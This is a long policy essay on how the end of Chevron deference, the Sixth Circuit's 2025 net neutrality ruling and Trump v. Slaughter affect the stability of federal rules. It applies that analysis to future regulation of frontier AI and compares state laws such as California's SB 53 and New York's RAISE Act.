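The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines two kinds of service. A telecommunications service carries information the user chooses between points the user chooses, without changing it, as a telephone line does. An information service offers "a capability" for acquiring, storing, processing or retrieving information over telecommunications. The FCC can regulate providers of telecommunications services as common carriers, which must charge reasonable rates and treat customers alike. It has much less power over information services.

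No service can be both a telecommunications service and an information service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). The D.C. Circuit had held that the FCC could impose net neutrality only on common carriers, so the agency's authority to impose it on broadband providers depended on which definition covered broadband. Both were plausible. Broadband carries a film from Netflix to a customer unchanged, which sounds like telecommunications, but it also lets the customer retrieve a film stored by Netflix, which sounds like an information service.

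| FCC order | How the FCC classified broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable internet only) | Supreme Court upheld it under *Chevron* in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | D.C. Circuit upheld it under *Chevron* in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service, with the rules withdrawn | D.C. Circuit upheld it under *Chevron* in 2019 |
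| 2024 | Telecommunications service, with the rules restored | Sixth Circuit struck it down without *Chevron* in 2025 |

The 2005 case *NCTA v. Brand X Internet Services* made the FCC's later reversals possible. Cable companies owned the lines into people's homes and sold internet access over them. The FCC had decided that the companies were "offering" customers only the finished internet service, not the underlying transmission. The Supreme Court found the word ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading. It added that the FCC could later change its position if it explained why and stayed within a reasonable reading. Democratic presidents favoured the stricter classification and Republican presidents the lighter one, and the D.C. Circuit accepted each in turn.

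### How the Sixth Circuit chose a reading

The FCC adopted its last net neutrality order in April 2024, two months before *Loper Bright*. Broadband companies sued in several courts, and a judicial panel sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court put the rules on hold on 12 July, ten days before most of them were due to take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025). In August it extended the hold, partly because it thought net neutrality was probably a major question.

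On 2 January 2025, three other judges of the Sixth Circuit struck down the whole order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). Judge Griffin did not need the major questions doctrine, because he found the answer in the words "offering of a capability". The FCC had argued that websites provide information services while broadband companies merely carry the traffic. Griffin replied that a company can provide an information service without storing or processing any information itself, as long as it gives customers the ability to retrieve it. He used 1990s dictionaries to show that "capability" meant such an ability.

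He found support elsewhere in the 1996 Act. In one section, Congress praised the internet for growing with little regulation and described a service that provides internet access as a type of information service. The FCC classified internet access that way in 1998 and held that view until 2015. Under *Loper Bright*, courts give more weight to early and consistent readings like this one.

The FCC objected that by this logic a telephone line is also an information service, since a caller retrieves information from the person at the other end. Griffin answered that "information" in the Act means something recorded, such as data on a server, and not a person's thoughts. Free Press (2025), an advocacy group that had joined the case to defend the rules, called this distinction baffling because phone calls now also travel as binary code and a lot of internet traffic is live speech. The group also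 argued that the FCC's early statements concerned services that bundled internet access with email and message boards, unlike modern broadband.

These objections weaken the court's claim that the meaning was plain. But the FCC's reading was also open to question, because Congress defined an information service as one that works "via telecommunications", so a service can carry data and still belong in that category. Judges who asked only whether a reading was reasonable could have upheld either one, and the D.C. Circuit upheld both. Griffin accepted that the FCC knew a great deal about the internet, but held that its expertise could not override the text.

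### A power to define that did not reach new technology

The ruling on mobile broadband matters more for AI because it concerned discretion that Congress had delegated to an agency. In 1993 Congress made mobile services common carriers if they connected with "the public switched network", and it let the FCC define that term by regulation. In 2015 and 2024 the FCC defined the network to include devices with internet addresses as well as those with telephone numbers. It argued that Congress had deliberately written a flexible statute.

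The D.C. Circuit had accepted this definition in 2016. Griffin rejected it, holding that in 1993 the phrase meant the telephone network and that "the" referred to a single network. His opinion also held that the FCC's power to define the term did not let it change that meaning "to adapt to new technology". Yet *Loper Bright* had listed the power to define a term as one way Congress delegates discretion. An agency can apparently have this power and still lose if its definition goes beyond what the words meant when Congress used them.

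An AI statute could run into the same problem. Suppose Congress regulates models by the amount of computing used in "training" and lets an agency define that word. Developers then find they can make a model much more capable by giving it more computing while it answers a question. The agency might want to count that computing too, but a court that followed Griffin could hold that "training" already had a settled meaning, which covered only computing used before the model was finished. Congress could reduce the risk by adding "or any other process that the agency determines has a similar effect", which would show the court that legislators expected the technology to change.

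### What happened after the ruling

The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case. In July 2025 the FCC, which had a Republican majority under Brendan Carr, a longtime opponent of net neutrality, deleted the rules from its regulations without inviting public comment. On 8 August Free Press and three other groups that had defended the rules said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. Free Press expected to lose and feared the justices would use the case to expand the major questions doctrine, which Justice Kavanaugh had already applied to the 2015 rules as an appeals judge.

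The dispute may return. In Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet* (2025), Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute said the ruling conflicted with decisions of two other appeals courts, and that he expected to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a later case. A future FCC could issue a new order and hope that a different court would hear the challenge. Unless another court disagrees with Griffin, though, only Congress can classify broadband as a telecommunications service. Members have introduced some bills that would do so, and others that would keep broadband an information service but impose basic net neutrality rules. The Congressional Research Service describes several from earlier Congresses, none of which became law.

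Griffin wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations". But Bressman and Stack (2025) point out in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* that the court could also have ended the vacillations by adopting the reading in the 2024 order. It chose the opposite reading, which changed the law again. Any final ruling would have given the industry stability, so stability was no reason to prefer the reading the court chose.

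### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FCC kept changing position because it could choose between two defined terms, each of which led to a complete set of rules. Federal law has nothing similar for frontier AI. Agencies have made few attempts to fit AI models into older statutes, so there are hardly any interpretations for a new president to reverse or a court to settle.

Federal AI policy has changed direction anyway. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the plan to make developers report large training runs. A president can always revoke a predecessor's order, whether or not courts defer to agencies. Ending *Chevron* therefore does not stabilize policy that rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements.

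The comparison would be closer if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, because administrations could then disagree over its definition of a "frontier developer" as they did over "information service" in the net neutrality dispute. To interpret "information service", Griffin could draw on the FCC's 1980 distinction between basic and computer-enhanced telephone services, which Congress adopted in 1996. Judges would have no similar history to draw on for "frontier developer", so lawyers would find it harder to predict which reading a court would call the best one.

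### How often agencies reversed themselves

Gorsuch treated net neutrality as typical of what agencies did under *Chevron*. To test whether it was, Bressman and Stack searched D.C. Circuit decisions from January 2004 to January 2024 for cases in which the court had found a statute ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading in a notice-and-comment rule. They found 96, and for each rule they checked whether the agency later reversed its reading. If *Chevron* encouraged reversals, they should have been common among these rules, because the court had confirmed that the statute allowed more than one reading.

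Bressman and Stack found three cases, or about 3 percent, in which an agency reversed a reading that a court had upheld. One was net neutrality. In another, the Department of Labor changed its position on whether certain union bodies with only public-sector members had to file financial reports. In the third, the Department of Education withdrew a rule that measured whether career programmes left students able to repay their loans, and later restored it. Bressman and Stack count net neutrality once, for the 2024 order. The FCC's 2018 order also reversed a reading that the D.C. Circuit had upheld, and including it would make four, which is still very few.

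The count of agency reversals includes only readings that are wholly inconsistent with the earlier one, so it may leave out large changes of policy. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took the gray wolf off the endangered species list in some states, then in most of the country, and then put it back after a court order. None of this counts as a reversal, because the agency never gave up its view that it could remove part of a species from the list. By the same test, an AI agency that raised its computing threshold tenfold would not have reversed itself, even if the change freed a developer from every duty under the rule.

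The study is also limited to one appeals court. It leaves out decisions in individual cases, such as the immigration ruling that first provoked Gorsuch's criticism, and rules that an agency dropped before a court had upheld them. A rule that the court upheld in 2023 had little time to be reversed. So the study is good evidence that agencies seldom abandoned a reading once a court had approved it, but it does not show how often federal policy changed in general.

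Bressman and Stack attribute the low number to the time and effort rulemaking takes. An agency that has spent years on a rule and won in court has little reason to start again, and presidents rarely undo their own administration's rules. Officials usually have a motive to reverse a rule only when the party in power changes. Even then, they must give good reasons, and a fuller explanation if people have relied on the old policy. Courts enforced those requirements under arbitrary-and-capricious review while *Chevron* was law.

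### Whether a few reversals deter investment

A small number of reversals could still do a lot of damage. The law professor Richard Pierce made this argument in 2021, after defending *Chevron* for many years. He thought growing hostility between the political parties had turned deference into a source of extreme instability, citing net neutrality, immigration and power-plant emissions. He argued that investors who expect government policy to change will discount a project's return, so some worthwhile projects never start. He estimated that hundreds of billions of dollars in business investment were at stake.

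Jonathan Masur had explained the mechanism in 2007, in *Judicial Deference and the Credibility of Agency Commitments*. Some investments pay off only while a particular rule remains in force. Companies may not make them if they doubt that the agency will keep the rule, even if its current officials intend to. Deference made an agency's promise to keep a rule less believable because a court would probably let later officials break it.

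Aaron Nielson's *Sticky Regulations* (2018) argues that changing a rule takes so long that companies can count on it lasting for some time, however courts interpret the statute. Slow rulemaking makes it hard for agencies to keep up with AI, but it also protects companies that have already complied.

A numerical example shows how Bressman and Stack's argument and Pierce's can both be right. Suppose a statute requires safety tests for every "frontier model", and an agency reads this to include copies that a developer has fine-tuned. The developer can build a testing laboratory for $60 million or pay an outside firm $10 million a year. If the rule lasts eight years, the outside firm costs $80 million, so building the laboratory saves $20 million. If a new administration drops the rule after two years, the outside firm would have cost $20 million, so building the laboratory wastes $40 million.

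Let *q* be the chance that the rule disappears after two years. The outside firm then costs 80 − 60*q* million dollars on average, so the laboratory is the better choice only if *q* is less than one third. A developer guided by the 3 percent in Bressman and Stack's data would build the laboratory. But if the rule divided the parties as net neutrality did, *q* could easily exceed one third, and the developer would hire the outside firm.

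Pierce's argument depends on how partisan AI rules turn out to be, because the average for all rules is a poor guide for developers to a rule that one party has promised to repeal. The FRONTIER Act has equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, which suggests that testing rules need not follow the pattern of net neutrality.

### The same developer after a change of president

Suppose a court applying *Chevron* upholds the rule on fine-tuned copies as reasonable. The developer learns only that the agency may read the statute this way. After the election, new officials propose that a fine-tuned copy is not a separate model, take comments, and issue a final rule explaining the change. A court will probably find that reasonable too, so whether the developer's decision about the laboratory turns out well depends partly on the election.

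Under independent review, the developer's position depends on which of three things the court decides:

- If the best reading of "frontier model" includes fine-tuned copies, the new officials cannot exclude them by rule. They might enforce the law weakly, but the duty remains, and the laboratory is probably worth building.
- If the best reading excludes them, the testing rule for copies is unlawful and no later administration can bring it back without Congress. The developer does not need the laboratory.
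- If Congress left the question to the agency, the new officials can change the answer as long as they give good reasons. The developer faces nearly the same risk as under *Chevron*.

The last outcome shows that an AI statute's flexibility for the agency can conflict with stability for developers. Words such as "as the Secretary determines" help an agency defend and update its rules, but they also let the next president's officials reverse them. Congress can limit this by settling the most important choices in the statute, for example by stating that fine-tuned copies count, and leaving the details of the tests to the agency.

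The developer also has to act before the court decides. Broadband companies learned that the 2024 rules were on hold only ten days before they were due to take effect. By then, an AI developer in their position would have had to hire staff and sign contracts for tests. If the final decision took three years, the developer would have released several generations of models without knowing whether the duty was legally valid.

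### New sources of uncertainty

Independent review removes one kind of uncertainty but adds others. Old rules are also easier to attack now, because *Corner Post* lets new companies challenge them. A developer that has relied on an old rule can no longer assume that the deadline for challenging it has passed.

Courts may also disagree with each other. Hemel (2025), in *Flips and Splits in Administrative Law*, describes *Loper Bright* as trading "flips", in which an agency changes the law over time, for "splits", in which the law differs from place to place. He compares their effects on economic efficiency, regulatory effectiveness, learning and individual choice, and tentatively concludes that the trade was worthwhile. The answer is less clear for an AI developer. A company that releases one model nationwide can't easily follow two readings at once, and would probably have to meet the stricter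 one everywhere. That would cost more than following a single lenient reading, but the company could plan for it.

When one order prompts lawsuits in several appeals courts, a single court can hear them together, as the Sixth Circuit did with the net neutrality cases. Its decision to set aside the order applied across the country. Courts are more likely to disagree when they interpret the same statute in separate enforcement cases, or when they review different orders years apart.

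Courts may also give less weight to an agency that keeps revising its rules. *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (Mendelson, 2024) argues that the Supreme Court has made *Skidmore* respect much less favourable to changes of position, just when agencies need to respond to new technologies. An AI agency that updated its testing rules every year could lose credibility in court if judges treated each update as an inconsistency. Bressman and Stack urge judges not to do this. Most of the amendments they found corrected details, changed dates or dealt with something other than the interpretation the court had upheld. The administrative law professor Kristin Hickman told Bloomberg Law that the confusion over *Skidmore* lets lawyers argue for whichever version suits their client, so companies will find it harder to predict how much weight a court will give an agency's explanation.

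The Supreme Court has also encouraged swings in agency policy through its decisions on the president's power to remove agency heads. Deacon and Litman (2025), in *Two Takes on Administrative Change from the Roberts Court*, see a tension between those decisions and *Loper Bright*. In *Loper Bright* the justices were suspicious of agencies that change their readings of statutes with each administration, but in the removal cases they insisted that presidents must be able to control who runs the agencies. Officials whom the president can dismiss are more likely to follow the president's wishes wherever a statute still gives them a choice.

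### How safe the old rulings are

Roberts tried to limit the disruption by protecting earlier decisions through statutory stare decisis. Judges and scholars disagree about how much he protected. The broadband companies argued that *Brand X* obliged the Sixth Circuit to treat broadband as an information service. Griffin ruled for them but rejected this argument. *Loper Bright* protects rulings that "specific agency actions" are lawful, and *Brand X* had upheld the 2002 order, not the 2024 one. The Congressional Research Service concludes that an order that survived under *Chevron* may be safe, but a new order relying on the same legal theory is not.

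Eli Nachmany of Harvard Law School takes a similar view in a forthcoming article, which Legal Theory Blog's *Nachmany on Deference Undisturbed* (2026) summarizes. He argues that a court that upheld a rule under *Chevron* decided only that the rule was valid, not what the statute meant. An agency may therefore still abandon the rule, but a later administration that wants it back cannot rely on the old ruling and has to defend its reading of the statute from the beginning. If courts agree, many older rules will be easier to remove than to restore.

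Appeals courts also disagree about how strongly to protect their own precedents on statutes. The Supreme Court is especially reluctant to overturn its earlier readings of statutes, since Congress can correct them. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the Fifth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit have declined to give their own decisions this extra protection, while five other appeals courts have given it to some degree. The difference could affect hundreds of rules. Appeals courts upheld agencies at *Chevron*'s second step more than 750 times between 2003 and 2013 alone. By comparison, the government in *Loper Bright* listed seventy Supreme Court cases that had relied on *Chevron*, and agencies had lost at least a quarter of them.

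Bressman and Stack want courts to leave these rulings in place unless they have an extraordinary reason to overturn them. Their data support this, because agencies almost never changed their readings and companies have planned around them. Frontier developers have less at stake than most, since few rules written for AI predate 2024. Uncertainty about the rulings matters more to a company that puts AI into a medical device or an aircraft, because it depends on decades of older regulation.

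### What industry has asked for

Companies that operate nationally have asked for a single federal rule on AI in place of differing state laws. Deference to agencies has not been industry's main request. *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (Route Fifty, September 2025) reported that FCC Chair Carr wanted the agency to consider overriding the state laws. The FCC asked whether those laws effectively prohibited telecommunications services and invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority, according to Regulatory Oversight. Industry filings urged the FCC to read section 253 of the Communications Act as giving it broad power to preempt state AI requirements, PYMNTS reported.

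The net neutrality ruling makes that request harder to grant. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate, and the broadband companies had just persuaded the Sixth Circuit that the FCC has little power over information services. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, a group of state attorneys general told the FCC that AI is also an information service. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, another group that had defended the net neutrality rules, said the question "isn't even a close call". *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, an article in the Federal Communications Law Journal, also considers the FCC highly unlikely to succeed.

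Under *Chevron*, the FCC could have asked a court to accept any reasonable reading of section 253. Now it would have to show that the best reading of that telecommunications provision gives it power over state AI laws.

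## Whether the change favours deregulation, industry or a party

Many companies want the FCC to override state AI laws, and the end of deference makes that harder. Yet opponents of regulation celebrated *Loper Bright* in 2024. ProPublica reported that Gun Owners of America thought the decision supplied "the thunder and lightning we need" against the Biden administration. If the decision does favour deregulation, it will hinder a future administration that wants binding rules for frontier AI more than one that wants none.

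### The argument that it is neutral

In *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies*, Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on regulation, calls the decision "nonpartisan" because in theory every administration will face the same standard of review. *Chevron* itself helped the Reagan administration loosen pollution rules, and deference suited Republicans because they expected to stay in charge. The legal blog Balkinization (2024) describes the doctrine as a product of its time, when Reagan was heading for a landslide and his party seemed likely to run the agencies for years.

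The Supreme Court was also rejecting broad claims of agency power under presidents of both parties before it overruled *Chevron*. In 2021, as SCOTUSblog notes, it struck down a pandemic eviction ban that had been in force under both Trump and Biden.

Independent review can favour regulation. *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes Kevin Minoli, the EPA's acting general counsel in Trump's first term. Minoli thinks some people wrongly take *Loper Bright* to mean that any uncertainty in a statute restricts the agency. Courts now resolve that uncertainty themselves, and they will sometimes find that the agency has the power it claimed.

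### Why doing nothing is easier to defend

The main objection to the neutral view is that an agency needs a statute to regulate a company, but not to leave it alone. For example, Congress might say that an agency "may" require safety tests for frontier models, and a court might then have to decide whether fine-tuned copies count as frontier models.

| | Officials want to test copies | Officials don't want to test copies |
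|---|---|---|
| Court holds that copies count | They can require tests | They can still require none |
| Court holds that copies don't count | They cannot require tests | Nothing changes |

The court's reading of the statute can defeat only officials who want to regulate. Under *Chevron*, the court would have accepted their reading if it was reasonable, so they are the only officials who lose from *Chevron*'s end. The imbalance shrinks if Congress writes "shall" instead of "may", because someone could then sue to make a reluctant agency act. It shrinks further if the statute imposes the duty directly on developers, although officials could still choose not to enforce it.

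Early cases fit this objection. On the day the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, a federal judge in Texas blocked a new Labor Department overtime rule from applying to the state. NOTUS's *Why Donald Trump’s Judicial Picks Will Be the Most Powerful Judges* reported that several courts cited *Loper Bright* when they blocked a rule against discrimination towards transgender students, and that experts had always expected the decision to affect Democratic presidents more. But the heavy losses for new rules that Craig counted all came in the last months of Biden's presidency, so they cannot show whether courts were hostile to new rules in general or to his administration's rules in particular.

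But repealing an existing rule is an action that the agency has to defend in court. If the agency says that the statute requires the repeal, the court will check that claim independently.

### Repeals that rely on *Loper Bright*

In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal unlawful rules, and of those agencies, the ones responsible for wildlife have relied on *Loper Bright* most directly. The Endangered Species Act protects listed animals from "harm", and for decades the agencies' definition of harm included damage to habitat. In July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service and NOAA Fisheries removed habitat from the definition. They argued that a regulation must match the statute's single best meaning and that the old definition did not.

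The Supreme Court had upheld the old definition in 1995, relying partly on *Chevron* and partly on its own analysis of dictionaries and other evidence, so lawyers disagree about how far statutory stare decisis protects it. Jeffrey McCoy of the conservative Pacific Legal Foundation told Stevenson that *Loper Bright* gave agencies an opening to "relook at old definitions". Jane Davenport of Defenders of Wildlife, which is suing over the change, answered that finding the best meaning is "the court's job, not the agency's job".

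Under *Chevron*, the agencies could have argued that the narrower definition was also reasonable. Now they have based the repeal on the claim that it is the best one. A court that disagrees will probably strike down the repeal, because courts normally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave for it. If the court agrees, no later administration can restore habitat protection under the same statutory wording. Independent review therefore gives both sides more to gain or lose here, without clearly favouring either.

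The administration has already lost one case of this kind. The EPA tightened its limit on soot under Biden. After the change of president, it said the rule rested on a legal error and asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down under *Loper Bright*. The court upheld the rule in June 2026. *Chevron* would probably not have helped the EPA either, because the agency took its new position in a lawsuit and not in a rule. But the ruling shows that an administration cannot get rid of a rule merely by telling a court that the statute forbids it.

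Another ruling favoured one part of industry over another. In October 2026, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Eighth Circuit refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on card payment fees. The challenger, a North Dakota truck stop called Corner Post, had argued that the regulator was too lenient because the cap let banks charge shops too much.

Republicans also have differing interests. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright’s Impact on the Political Realm* (2026) summarizes a series of essays suggesting that opposition between "business-minded" and "antistatist" conservatives may grow now that *Chevron* no longer helps unite them. They already have reason to disagree about AI, since a single federal rule would suit many large developers but also add to federal power.

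### How different presidents' rules fared

Figures from before 2024 can help test whether *Chevron* had protected one party more than the other. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *New Study Clarifies How Rules from Different Presidents and Agencies Have Fared* (2024) covers all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to 2023. Most faced no court challenge. Among the challenged rules, the share that survived has generally fallen since the Clinton administration, although Biden's rules did somewhat better than those of Trump's first term.

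Presidents were losing more often well before *Loper Bright*, and deference did not protect an administration that set out to deregulate. The institute also found that recently appointed judges were citing *Chevron* much less in these cases, so part of the change that people attribute to 2024 had already happened. The comparison does not isolate the effect of deference, because a rule can also fail in court for poor reasoning or skipped procedures, and success varied widely between agencies.

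### Whether judges side with their party

Even a neutral doctrine can produce partisan results if it gives judges more freedom to follow their own preferences. In October 2026 Arvind Salem, Federico Holm and James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform looked for signs of this in 83 of the 91 cases from the Center's earlier study. They excluded two cases decided by magistrate judges, whom presidents do not appoint, and cases in which the judge had little discretion, such as those that an old *Chevron* ruling controlled.

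They expected judges who disliked a rule to call the statute unambiguous, since agencies usually lose those cases, and judges who liked it to find that the statute gave the agency discretion, since agencies usually win those. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) quotes their counts.

| Judge's appointing party | Party behind the agency's reading | Cases | Judge found statute unambiguous | Judge found delegated discretion |
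|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democratic | 39 | 12 (31%) | 7 (18%) |
| Republican | Republican | 14 | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) |
| Democratic | Republican | 12 | 2 (17%) | 3 (25%) |
| Democratic | Democratic | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

Republican appointees called the statute unambiguous in 31 percent of cases about Democratic readings, against 11 percent for Democratic appointees. The researchers predicted this pattern, but if a judge's party made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in this direction about one time in ten. Other comparisons depend on even fewer cases. If Republican appointees had called the statute unambiguous in one more of the cases about Republican readings, their figure for those cases would have risen from 21 to 29 percent, almost the same as for Democratic readings. Contrary to the prediction, Democratic appointees found discretion slightly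 more often for Republican readings than for Democratic ones.

The counts also record how judges described the statute, not which side won. Salem, Holm and Goodwin acknowledge that "limited data" prevents firm conclusions but still see a "troubling picture". Their organization campaigns for stronger regulation and criticized *Loper Bright* from the start of its work on these cases.

Ryan Mulvey, whose foundation opposed *Chevron*, replied that nearly 3,000 federal trial-court decisions now cite *Loper Bright*, so 83 cases are far too few. Mulvey also thinks Democratic administrations are more likely to stretch their statutes, which would explain why their readings lose. That does not explain why Republican and Democratic appointees treated those administrations' readings differently, unless the two groups heard different kinds of cases, which they may well have. Mulvey points out that trial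 courts assign cases at random, but challengers choose which court to sue in, and those with a strong ideological case will look for sympathetic judges.

Older research suggests that *Chevron* reduced partisan voting but did not end it. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found in 2006 that appeals judges reviewing the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board still tended to vote in line with their party. In 2018 Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker studied a larger set of appeals and found that judges' politics mattered less when they applied *Chevron*. But judges had some freedom to decide whether *Chevron* applied, and may have skipped it in the cases they cared about most.

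Partisan differences are large in cases where judges do not defer. Natasha Brunstein surveyed 21 challenges to Biden-era actions in which judges addressed the major questions doctrine. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *At End of Term, Court Pummels Agencies in Four Landmark Cases*, Democratic appointees upheld the action in eight and Republican appointees struck it down in nine, so 17 of the 21 followed party lines. Raw Story's *Experts sound alarm on Trump’s army of 'superstar' judges* cites a New York Times count of appeals rulings on Trump's agenda in 2025, in which Trump's appointees sided with him 92 percent of the time, other Republican appointees 68 percent and Democratic appointees 27 percent. Those disputes ranged well beyond agencies' readings of statutes, but the 65-point gap between Trump's appointees and Democratic appointees is much wider than any plausible effect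 of deference on win rates.

A rule on frontier AI would probably divide judges this sharply only if it had already divided the parties. In that case, whether the rule survived could depend more on which court heard the challenge than on the quality of the agency's evidence.

### Capture and the few companies that understand frontier AI

Both sides of the deference debate worry about capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Justice Gorsuch gave an early example in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). William Humphrey, a former congressman, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. He had close connections with Northwest timber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

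Opponents of *Chevron* can argue that deference protects a captured agency's reading of a statute. Suppose a statute requires "independent" audits of frontier developers, and the agency decides that an auditor can be independent even if the developer owns part of it. A court that deferred to the agency might accept this as a reasonable reading, while a court that decided for itself would be more likely to reject it. But if Congress wrote "independent, as determined by the agency", that delegation would give the agency more latitude to define the word, whether the agency was diligent or captured.

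Supporters of deference answer that litigation favours those who can pay for it. A developer can nearly always sue over a rule that costs it money, but a member of the public who fears a catastrophe usually cannot, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. Kim (2026), in *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks*, advises trade associations that they now have more chances to challenge burdensome rules but may also lose rules their members depend on. A large AI company might well defend a costly testing rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

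Frontier AI strengthens both arguments, because a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about their own models. An agency with a small staff will depend on them for data, tests and often recruits, and may gradually adopt their view of what is dangerous. If the agency resists, the companies can afford to fight it in court. Independent review helps against capture only if somebody with money and a legal injury challenges the agency's lenient reading of the law. For frontier AI, that might be a rival developer or a state government. Neither is sure to share the public's interests, and rival developers may all prefer the same lenient rule.

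### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the independent expert

Supporters of deference have often seen agencies as expert bodies somewhat removed from politics. Congress gave the FTC that distance by letting the president remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, after President Roosevelt fired Commissioner Humphrey. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds.

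On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision six to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises the president's executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove the people in charge. He doubted that independence had ever led to "a promised land of technocratic governance", and thought it often just gave Congress more influence. Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that some decisions should depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good" as well as on who holds office (quoted in Ms. Magazine, 2026).

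The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide how much power the president has to remove lower-ranking officials. The ruling may also affect job protections for ordinary civil servants, who include most of an agency's technical staff.

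The decision weakens the argument that courts should defer to agencies because their expertise is independent. The FTC's engineers and economists know as much as before, but a judge now has more reason to wonder whether the agency's reading of a statute reflects their analysis or an instruction from the White House. CHRO Association's *Supreme Court Gives President Free Reign to Shape Federal Agencies*, written for employers, predicts that courts will give agencies "even less credence" and that regulations will change more with each administration.

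Presidential control of the independent commissions, however, strengthens the accountability argument for deference. Justice Stevens defended deference in *Chevron* partly because agencies answer to an elected president. That was only loosely true of the independent commissions, but it is now true of nearly all of them. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) identifies a benefit in letting presidents oversee the commissions' rules as they do other agencies' rules. Such oversight could stop the FTC and the FCC from making contradictory demands of the same AI developer.

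Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave the commissions broad powers when it believed that no president would control them. "The ability to judge disputes in-house remains, but now the house is white," he wrote. He imagined a business that the president dislikes surviving one agency's investigation, then facing a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. The leading AI developers are few and conspicuous, so they would be easy to pressure in this way. If *Chevron* had survived, a president could also have relied on courts to accept each agency's reasonable reading of its own powers. Independent judicial review now limits the president as well as agency experts, so people who distrust a particular president have a reason to value it whatever they think of regulation.

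*Slaughter* also limits how Congress can design an AI regulator. Congress probably cannot protect commissioners from being fired at will by the president if they write binding rules for developers or order dangerous models off the market. Roberts left room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power, so Congress might still set up one that tests models and reports the results to legislators. For a regulator with executive powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests other safeguards, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These safeguards would make it harder for one president to reverse the agency's policies, but they could also leave it unable to act in an emergency.

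## Whether authority over frontier AI moves to the states

States could fill part of the gap if federal agencies struggle to regulate frontier AI. The president cannot dismiss state officials, and *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state law. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. It is unclear whether the end of Chevron deference contributed much to these laws.

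### Deference in state courts

*Loper Bright* rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not bind state agencies or state courts. When a state agency interprets a state statute, the state's own administrative law applies. Dean Ball pointed this out in Hyperdimensional within a week of the decision, writing that the ruling had little or no bearing on SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a state regulator for frontier models.

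Craig found 28 state court decisions that cited *Loper Bright* in the six months after it was decided. Michigan's court of appeals wrote that the case had "no particular relevance" to a dispute over state law. Other courts were less direct, and their approaches to state agencies differ widely.

| State | How courts treat a state agency's reading of an unclear statute |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | They follow it unless it is "palpably erroneous" |
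| Vermont, North Dakota | They have usually deferred, and left open whether to change |
| California | They give it weight depending on the circumstances, much as under *Skidmore* |
| Indiana | They decide for themselves, because the legislature abolished deference from July 2024 |
| North Carolina | They decide for themselves, following a state supreme court ruling in December 2024 |
| Colorado, Wisconsin | They decide for themselves |

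Hawaii's supreme court went furthest in rejecting *Loper Bright*. It praised *Chevron* for letting agencies apply old statutes to situations that legislators could not have foreseen, which is also the main argument for deference on AI. In Indiana, Justice Goff borrowed from Justice Kagan's dissent to argue that his colleagues had moved too far away from deference.

State courts follow *Loper Bright* when they interpret federal statutes. Otherwise the decision is only persuasive authority, and so far it has mostly persuaded courts that already refused to defer to agencies. Craig's sample is small, though, and includes no decision from New York or Illinois.

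### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover nearly the same companies. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, all of whom must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

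| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
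| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
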